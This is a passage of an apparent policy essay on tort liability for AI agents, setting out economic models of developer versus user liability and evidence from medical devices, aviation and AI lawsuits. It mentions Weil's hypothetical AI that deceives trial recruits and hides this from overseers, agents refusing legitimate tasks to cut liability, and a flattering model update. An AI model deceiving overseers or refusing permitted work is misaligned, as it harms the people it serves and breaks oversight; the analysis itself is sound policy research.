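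We assume for now that every victim sues, that everyone can pay, and that users cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. If users must pay for every loss, they check, because spending $300 on checking saves each of them $500. The developer bears none of the losses, so it spends nothing on safety. The total cost is $8 million, twice the lowest possible.

Under strict developer liability, the developer spends $2 million to save $8 million. Users owe nothing and do not check, which is the right decision in this example.

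Negligence produces the same precautions. The developer would be careless to leave out a $2 million step that averts $8 million of losses, so it adds the step and then owes nothing. Users are not careless if they skip a $300 check, since it would now avert only $100 of loss. Victims therefore bear the remaining $2 million of losses. The agent's price has to cover only the $200 per user spent on the step, while under strict liability it would also have to cover $200 of expected damages. As in Shavell's taxi problem, a business that gains $300 from the agent would rent it under negligence, although its use costs society $400.

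### When each side relies on the other

Shared liability is less predictable. Suppose the developer pays 30% of every loss and the user pays 70%. If users are not checking, the step saves the developer 30% of $8 million, or $2.4 million, and is worth its price. If users are checking, the step averts only $4 million of losses. The developer's share of that is $1.2 million, which is less than the step's price, so the developer leaves it out.

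Users' choice likewise depends on what the developer does. A check costs each user $300. It saves them $350 (70% of $500) if the developer hasn't taken the step, but only $70 if it has. Two outcomes are therefore stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. Either the developer takes the step and users don't check, which costs $4 million, or users check and the developer doesn't take the step, which costs $8 million.

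The developer never invests if its share is below 25%, because its part of the $8 million is then less than $2 million. It always invests if its share is above 40%, because users then bear too little of the loss to bother checking and the developer cannot rely on them. Between 25% and 40%, either investing or not investing can be stable.

D'Antoni and Tabbach found the same pattern for victims whom money cannot fully compensate. They note that the law on pedestrian crossings is much the same in North America, Italy and Israel, yet drivers in parts of the United States and Canada usually stop, while pedestrians in Italy and Israel have to look out for themselves. They also show that requiring the party with the more expensive precaution to act first guarantees the efficient outcome.

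With AI agents, the developer usually acts first, and users can see whether the agent has a confirmation screen. At a 30% share, the developer pays $2.6 million in total if it adds the screen but only $1.5 million if it doesn't, because users will start checking when there is no screen. A developer that anticipates this will leave the screen out, so a share between 25% and 40% may work no better than a share of 10%.

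| Rule | Precautions | Total cost | Who bears the remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| User liability | User checks | $8 million | Users |
| Strict developer liability | Confirmation step | $4 million | Developer |
| Negligence | Confirmation step | $4 million | Victims |
| Developer's fixed share below 25% | User checks | $8 million | Both, by share |
| Fixed share from 25% to 40% | Either one | $4 million or $8 million | Both, by share |
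| Fixed share above 40% | Confirmation step | $4 million | Both, by share |

### The doctrines in these terms

Real doctrines fit these rows only roughly. The large chatbots' terms of service are written to make users liable. *Cox* in effect does the same for copyright when the user is the infringer, because it leaves the copyright owner little chance of winning against the developer. Representative Trahan's draft bill would impose strict liability on developers. The Munich copyright rulings come close to strict developer liability for injunctions, but not for damages, which require at least negligence.

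Product liability is not fully strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how American product liability has moved towards negligence for design defects and warnings. The EU's new directive also requires a defect, and a court may not find one if the developer has added a confirmation step. The victims could then be left with the remaining losses, as under negligence.

American juries divide damages by fault, which is better than a fixed share. A developer that adds the step is no longer at fault. If it omits the step while its users check, it is the only careless party and owes the whole $5 million, so it has good reason to invest. That incentive weakens if the percentages don't depend on what the parties did, either because a contract has fixed them or because jurors tend to blame the user. Participants in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues often moved the software's share of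 the blame to users or victims, which gives some reason to worry about how jurors would assign fault.

All of this assumes that the law compensates the loss. If it does not, as with business data under the EU directive, it gives nobody a reason to spend anything, and the total stays at $10 million unless another claim is available.

### Defendants who cannot pay

A developer with only $1.5 million will not spend $2 million on the step under any of these rules, because the most it can lose is $1.5 million, whether it causes $2 million of damage or $10 million. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm and treats the liability as $30,000. Under strict developer liability, the users would not check either, so nobody would take any care.

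Shavell showed that the problem is milder under negligence, because taking care removes liability instead of only making it less likely. Suppose the developer has $3 million. Under strict liability, it would have $1 million left after paying for the step and still face about $2 million of claims, so it would lose everything with or without the step and has no reason to add it. Under negligence, it would add the step and keep $1 million. In this example, strict liability gives only developers with more than $4 million a reason to add the step, while negligence does so for those with more than $2 million.

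Such developers also have little reason to insure. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, 70% of the premium covers losses he would never have borne. Shavell (2005) therefore examined laws that require a minimum level of assets for anyone engaging in a risky activity. Compulsory insurance is another option, but it improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is and adjust the premium to match.

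The problem also arises with harms short of catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies it in AI legal services, where the providers are often young companies that have little money and limit their liability by contract. Such a company may owe a client far more for one missed deadline than it can pay.

Users can be judgment-proof too. Under user liability, a business with $20,000 expects to pay only $200 a year, so it would lose money on a $300 check that saves half of that. In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier recommend making the manufacturer pay whatever the user cannot. In the example, the developer would owe $80,000 per accident, and the $200 step would save it $640 per user. Hay and Spier add that this rule can distort product safety if some users are much richer than others, in which case user liability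 may be better.

### What users and courts can see

User liability looks much better if users can recognise a safe agent. An agent without the step costs each user $800 a year in checks and expected damages, compared with $200 for an agent with it. Users would pay up to $600 more for the step, which costs the developer $200 per user, so the developer would add it. Hay and Spier accordingly find that users with enough money should bear the responsibility alone. Their finding suits a confirmation screen, which a customer can see in a demonstration, but not training, because a demonstration doesn't show how often an agent will go wrong.

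Courts have the same difficulty. Suppose the $2 million precaution is better training, and courts can only sometimes tell when a developer has skipped it. Under negligence, the developer will spend the money only if it expects to lose more than one case in five, or more than two in five if its users check the outputs. Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer pays for the harm regardless of how it trained the model.

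Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, similarly argues that only strict liability gives developers a reason to look for new precautions, because negligence requires only established ones. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to reform negligence. Victims could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect. An agent that wipes a stranger's records might well meet this test. The reform would help victims with proof, but it would not reward safety research beyond what a jury considers reasonable.

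Even strict liability rewards research too little if competitors can copy the results. Suppose five developers have identical agents, and a research programme costing $3 million a year would remove the remaining $2 million of yearly losses for each of them. The programme would save the five $10 million a year, but none of them will spend $3 million alone to save $2 million. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem among companies that deploy AI, because each pays for all of its own checking while the resulting tools and knowledge benefit everyone. Weil would address it with prizes and subsidies.

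### Cheaper ways to reduce liability

In the model, the developer can respond to liability only by making the agent safer. Real developers have other options, some of which make matters worse.

A developer can avoid finding out what its model might do. Tests for destructive behaviour produce the documents a victim needs to prove carelessness, just as Google's early caution about a chatbot became evidence against it in *Garcia*. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious flaw that no change to the liability rules can fix, because society depends on developers to discover what their models might do. Strict liability should weaken the motive to avoid testing, since ignorance does not reduce what the developer owes, but test results could still help a victim prove causation or win punitive damages. Ramakrishnan proposes that government institutions or independent experts make sure developers investigate.

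Strict liability can also lead the agent to refuse too much. Suppose a task is worth $20 to the user and carries $2 of expected damages. A developer that charges a flat subscription earns nothing extra from the task, so under strict liability it saves $2 by having the agent refuse. Competition limits this because users will leave an agent that refuses too often. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits the developer does not capture. Weil replies that the government can subsidise those benefits directly, and that letting developers impose risks on others is a poorly targeted subsidy.

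Disclaimers cost developers less than safety measures or refusals. Suppose a warning in the terms persuades courts to reduce the developer's share of liability from 45% to 35%. If the developer then drops the safety step and its users start checking, its own costs fall from $2.9 million to $1.75 million while the total cost doubles. A general warning that the agent makes mistakes should therefore do little to reduce the developer's liability when the developer could have fixed the mistake for less. Under the EU directive, a warning cannot make a defective product safe, which removes much of the incentive to rely on disclaimers.

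Finally, the developer can publish the weights and give up control. Where responsibility depends on control, this may reduce its liability without making the model safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that businesses building on an open-weight model generally end up with less safety investment in total, because no provider's spending benefits them all. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified its published model to make a weapon. But if publication merely helped competitors catch up, and another company then neglected safety to stay ahead, no court would trace the resulting harm back to the weights. Weil takes this as a reason to consider regulating open-weight releases directly.

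### Models of the AI supply chain

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents an economic model in which a professional, such as a doctor or an architect, considers a decision that could harm a third party. The professional can buy an AI recommendation and pay to check it, though the check sometimes misses an error. The developer has already invested in accuracy, but nobody outside the company can see how much.

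If the user is liable, the user decides correctly when to rely on the AI and when to check it, but the developer has no reason to invest in accuracy that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in it, but the user has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that user liability is better only if it makes users check and the checking is important enough. As the technology improves, checking matters less, so the better rule may change from user to developer liability.

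They also find that developer liability can make professionals use AI too little, because professionals know they will have little reason to check it and fear for their reputations if it fails. Better human checking can also lead to a less accurate AI system. The case for user liability weakens further if the developer can be made liable only when the user checked, but this rule requires a court to be able to verify the check. For an AI agent, a log of which plans the user opened might be enough.

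The model also offers an explanation for copyright indemnities. Promising to pay customers' damages gives a developer a reason to invest, and customers can see that promise even when they cannot see the training.

Tsoy studies a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Each business can add its own safety training, but the provider's training benefits all of them. The provider may spend too little on safety training because its fees do not fully compensate it for that benefit.

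Tsoy finds that merely splitting existing liability between the provider and the businesses does not change what anyone invests in safety, because the provider raises its fees by the amount of liability it takes on. This result differs from the thresholds of 25% and 40% because Tsoy's businesses negotiate their fees after the provider has chosen its safety investment, so the fees reflect that investment. The 10,000 users cannot negotiate in this way. How the law splits liability should therefore matter little when a developer deals with a large bank that has its own lawyers, but a great deal when it deals with a bakery that accepts the terms without negotiating.

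Adding new liability for the provider without reducing what the businesses already owe has a less certain effect. It makes safety more valuable, but it also lowers profits and shrinks the scale over which safety investment earns a return. Tsoy finds that safety investment rises if additional training can remove most of the harm. Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

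Rules aimed at only one level can also backfire. Fast Company Middle East compares them to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but exempts large suppliers, which then relax their own controls. According to Tsoy, in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak safety regulation could reduce safety investment in this way. Tsoy's own model, which treats competition and bargaining in more detail, does not produce that effect.

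### Punitive damages for near misses

An extreme catastrophe would make any developer judgment-proof. If an AI system caused $1 trillion of damage, the company would go bankrupt and most victims would get nothing, so the threat of liability for the catastrophe deters too little. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, from developers whose systems cause small accidents that could easily have been much worse.

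In Weil's example, an AI system assigned to recruit patients for a risky drug trial deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. It awards each victim $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation, so the developer pays for the risk it took as well as the harm it did. Weil would combine this with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

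Current American law is an obstacle to such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to set them at a large multiple of the compensation, such as the 200 times in this example. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that an award of this kind might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that accidents that reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find. Trout also argues that juries would have to guess the probability of a catastrophe, and that their guesses would vary so much that developers might prefer to spend on lawyers. Weil defends the guesswork on the grounds that every policy against catastrophic risk rests on some estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. That is a fair point against regulators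 who must decide in advance, but it does not make a probability of 0.2% any easier to distinguish from 0.02%, and using the lower figure would cut the award from $2 billion to $200 million.

Weil concedes a more basic weakness, which is that the scheme depends on near misses. If only one dangerous deployment in ten produced a near miss, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, unless courts multiplied the award by ten. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this and proposed that damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is sensible in principle, but it gives the jury another quantity to estimate.

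D'Antoni and Tabbach offer a separate argument for punitive damages that needs no estimate of catastrophe. Higher damages make the party with the cheaper precaution less likely to rely on the other party. In the model with 10,000 users and a 30% share, suppose punitive damages triple the developer's damages and leave the users' share unchanged. The developer then pays $3.8 million in total with the step and $4.5 million without it, so it adds the step even if it knows users would otherwise check. Doubling would not be enough for a developer that anticipates users' checking, because it would pay $3.2 million with the step and $3 million without it.

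Trout would replace the punitive damages with a fee that developers pay to the government before each large training run. The government would cover the catastrophic losses and set the fee using a survey of experts, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. Part of the money would add to what developers choose to spend on safety research, with larger additions for projects that several developers support. Developers would know the price of a risk before they took it. Because they would also take part in the survey, they would have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

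## Evidence on whether liability makes products safer

In the invented example of the agent with 10,000 users, the developer always works out what liability will cost and acts on the answer. Economists have tried to measure what real companies and users do, mostly in medicine and aviation. Their results are mixed, partly because they studied different kinds of liability and different people who could have prevented the harm.

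### Research budgets and a five-cent polymer

Viscusi and Moore published one of the first large studies in 1993, using data on big American firms in the 1980s. Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development. At average liability costs the increase was about 15%, but at very high costs the effect was negative. The study compared different firms at one time, and a firm with new and risky products might have both high premiums and a large research budget. It also didn't measure how much of the research made products safer. AI developers already spend enormous sums on research, so the study is little help in predicting how liability would change the way they divide the money.

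Galasso and Luo examined a case in which liability clearly did harm. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, which turned out to break up in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the business. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

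DuPont then stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and other suppliers withdrew too. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 36% compared with other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants, which were at the centre of the lawsuits. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries some of those devices might have caused.

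They suggest that AI could have the same problem, because its harms are hard to predict and many of the businesses that use it are small enough to go bankrupt. A company that sells access to a general model is a little like DuPont. But DuPont could not make a jaw implant safer and earned almost nothing from it, whereas a developer can change how its model behaves and may earn a good deal from the customer. A developer under pressure would probably forbid a few risky uses, such as medical advice, before it stopped selling to other businesses. Judging by the DuPont case, a defence that works only after a full trial may not keep a supplier in the market.

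### What device makers did during lawsuits

Suing the manufacturer itself had milder effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a large group of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Applications from competitors selling the same type also fell, by roughly half as much. The litigation lasted about seven years on average, and applications recovered from about the second year after it ended. Applications for other types of device did not fall.

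The new devices also looked safer. Among the problems that doctors and companies reported, the share involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during the litigation than for earlier ones, and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients had each device, so they could measure how serious the reported problems were but not how often they happened. The companies also filed more safety-related patents during the litigation, which is consistent with a real improvement.

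Some companies seem to have held back new devices because a plaintiff might use a redesign as evidence against the old one. AI companies have the same worry, but a developer can change a hosted chatbot overnight without a regulator's approval, and waiting seven years would leave it with an outdated product. The slowdown may therefore be less likely to occur in AI than the shift towards safety.

Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept millions of reports about certain devices out of its public database. The same study found that reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. If that holds for AI, a developer that does not disclose its agents' accidents will face fewer claims, however bad the accidents are.

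### Pilots who could no longer sue

These studies covered companies, but in AI cases the user can often prevent the harm too. The best evidence on users comes from small aircraft. In 1994 Congress barred product liability claims against their makers once an aircraft was 18 years old. The bar applied immediately to about 65% of the fleet, and to each remaining aircraft when it reached that age.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) treats this exemption as an unusually clean test. The manufacturer could do little to change an aircraft it had designed nearly two decades earlier, so any sudden change when the aircraft turned 18 had to come from owners and pilots. Owners flew the exempted aircraft less, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and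 Moral Hazard*, reports that the chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% in the final version of the study.

The aviation result does not show that people will use AI agents more carefully if developers are not liable. A pilot who crashes is usually among the victims, and after 1994 the pilot's family could no longer recover from the manufacturer, so pilots had more reason to take care. In the file-deletion case, the supplier bears the loss, so the business that gave the vague instruction would have no more reason to take care than before unless the law made it pay instead. The result applies much better to a user who loses their own files. It also comes from old products that their makers no longer controlled, as is true of a downloaded model but not a hosted one.

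Aviation suggests that liability can also reduce safety by raising prices. Liability costs for small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) concludes that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. People kept flying old aircraft, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%. Some built their own from kits or plans, and homebuilt aircraft crash more often. The United States also had two recessions in that decade, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales. If liability makes hosted AI agents expensive or overcautious, some users will download a model and remove its safeguards, much as some people built their own aircraft.

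### Accident rates after tort reform

American states changed their liability laws at different times from the 1980s on, usually to help defendants. Researchers can therefore compare accident rates in states that had changed a rule with rates in states that had not.

*Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) linked the tort reforms of 1981 to 2000 to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting road accidents. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability makes medicines, safety equipment and doctors cheaper, so people use more of them. But the reduction they attributed to product liability reform, a little under 4%, disappeared when they allowed each state to have its own long-term trend in deaths. The paper is therefore weak evidence about product liability, though the mechanism is plausible for any AI product that prevents more harm than it causes. Their earlier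 paper, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (2006), estimated that the reforms had led to about 7,500 more road deaths.

Many states restricted joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect all damages from one defendant. This reform bears directly on how damages are divided between developer and user. In *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009) allowed for state trends and found that accidental deaths, excluding road accidents and drug overdoses, fell by 2.8% after such a restriction. They argue that a rich defendant who owes only its own share has a reason to bring the other careless parties into court, and that those parties then take more care.

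This is only weak evidence against the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to make careless AI companies and users jointly liable, because the deaths were mostly from falls, drownings and similar accidents, and the drop was concentrated among small children and the elderly. Rubin and Shepherd had found that the same reform had no significant effect on those deaths and increased road deaths.

In both studies of non-road accidents, accidental deaths rose after a different reform. Some states began subtracting from the damages whatever the victim's own insurance had already paid, so a careless defendant might owe nothing. Carvell and colleagues found that the increase in deaths faded after four or five years.

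The clearest sign that liability prevents injuries comes from medical malpractice. Five states capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that such caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. According to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review for Jotwell, their earlier working paper found an increase of 10% to 15% compared with 26 states that had no new caps.

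Engstrom found this surprising, because only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue and doctors' insurance premiums usually don't depend on their records. Deaths did not visibly rise, which may be why studies that count only deaths had missed the effect. Studies of AI could miss an effect in the same way, because most of an agent's mistakes will be lost files and wrong payments, and a study that counted only disasters would not detect whether liability had reduced these smaller mistakes.

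### What AI companies changed when people sued

Stability AI made the narrowest change. After Getty sued in 2023, Stability blocked the prompts that Getty said produced copies of its photographs. This in effect gave Getty what it wanted from that part of the case, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The lawsuit almost certainly caused the change, since nobody else had complained about those prompts. But blocking prompts does not change the model, so a differently worded request might still produce a copy. Stability also removed watermarked pictures from the training data for later versions, which addresses the cause more directly, though the experts agreed that even this could not prevent every watermark.

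The changes at Character.AI and OpenAI were broader, and it is harder to say what caused them.

| Change | Nearest lawsuit | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI announces stronger protections for minors, October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued that week | National press coverage of her son's death |
| Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, December 2024 | Two families in Texas had sued days earlier | An investigation by the Texas attorney general |
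| OpenAI introduces parental controls, September 2025 | The Raines had sued a month earlier | A Federal Trade Commission inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors, November 2025 | Garcia had sued 13 months earlier, and more families in September | The same inquiry, a new California law on companion chatbots and a Senate bill to ban them for minors |

The first three changes came so soon after a lawsuit that the lawsuit probably affected at least their timing. The last and most drastic change, the ban, fits the other explanations better. Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it announced the ban, a day after two senators introduced their bill. No comparable change seems to have followed within weeks of Judge Conway's ruling in May 2025, which let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

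OpenAI had also made changes before the Raines sued. It withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and in early August it added reminders to take a break and promised to get better at noticing distress. That same month it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model, then brought it back for paying customers within days because users missed it. Customers can therefore push a company away from the safer design as well as towards it. That pressure is a reason to want liability, but it also makes the effect of any one lawsuit harder to isolate.

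A new safeguard also does not prove that fewer people were harmed. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated model gave unsatisfactory answers in sensitive mental health conversations 65% to 80% less often. That is a large improvement and may well have helped people, but OpenAI designed the tests, and they measured the model's answers rather than injuries.

### Insurers: exclusions and audits

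Insurers can put pressure on a company long before a court does, by charging careless customers more or refusing to cover them. But some have tried to avoid the risk instead. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to almost any use of AI, while AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims for injury or property damage. The exclusions took effect in January 2026.

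If a shop has such an exclusion and its chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with descaler, the shop has to pay the damages itself. That gives the shop a strong reason to test the chatbot or do without one. But the injured customer is also more likely to win against a shop that cannot pay.

Other insurers have started to sell cover made for AI. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, against losses from malfunctioning chatbots and other AI tools. Armilla assesses the system first, and the policy pays only if the system later performs worse than expected. A business that buys a bad agent must therefore still pay for the agent's usual mistakes, which gives it a reason to choose a good one. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, ties cover for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. The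 audit includes attempts to make the agent misbehave.

These conditions resemble a premium that depends on care, which economists consider necessary for insurance to improve safety. It is unknown whether they work. No insurer seems to have published figures showing that customers who passed its tests later had fewer claims, and the policies are probably too new for that. After Vitek's bankruptcy, the suppliers that stayed in the implant market also demanded proof of insurance from their customers. This protected the suppliers, but Galasso and Luo point out that it reduced the customers' profits and therefore their incentive to innovate.

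### Data that nobody publishes

AI developers do not publish their safety spending in enough detail to measure the effect of a ruling. Company accounts usually give one total for research and development, which includes safety training. That training is hard to separate out even in principle, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. If a company moved fifty engineers to work on confirmation steps the day after losing a case, its accounts would not show the change.

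Accident figures would be even more useful than spending figures. Helland and Tabarrok had official records of aircraft accidents. Galasso and Luo had a public database of device problems but did not know how many people used each device. AI developers, by contrast, know how many tasks their agents perform, but nobody keeps a public record of how many of those tasks cause accidents, such as a wrongly deleted folder.

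Even with good figures, researchers would learn little about developers by comparing states. A developer usually sells the same model in Colorado and Kansas, so if a ruling in one state changes the product, it changes in both. Rubin and Shepherd had a milder form of this problem with medicines, which sell at national prices. Deployers are easier to compare because many are local. When Colorado's rule on automated decisions takes effect in January 2027, a researcher could check whether employers there start testing their hiring tools more than employers in Kansas do, if both keep records and agree to share them.
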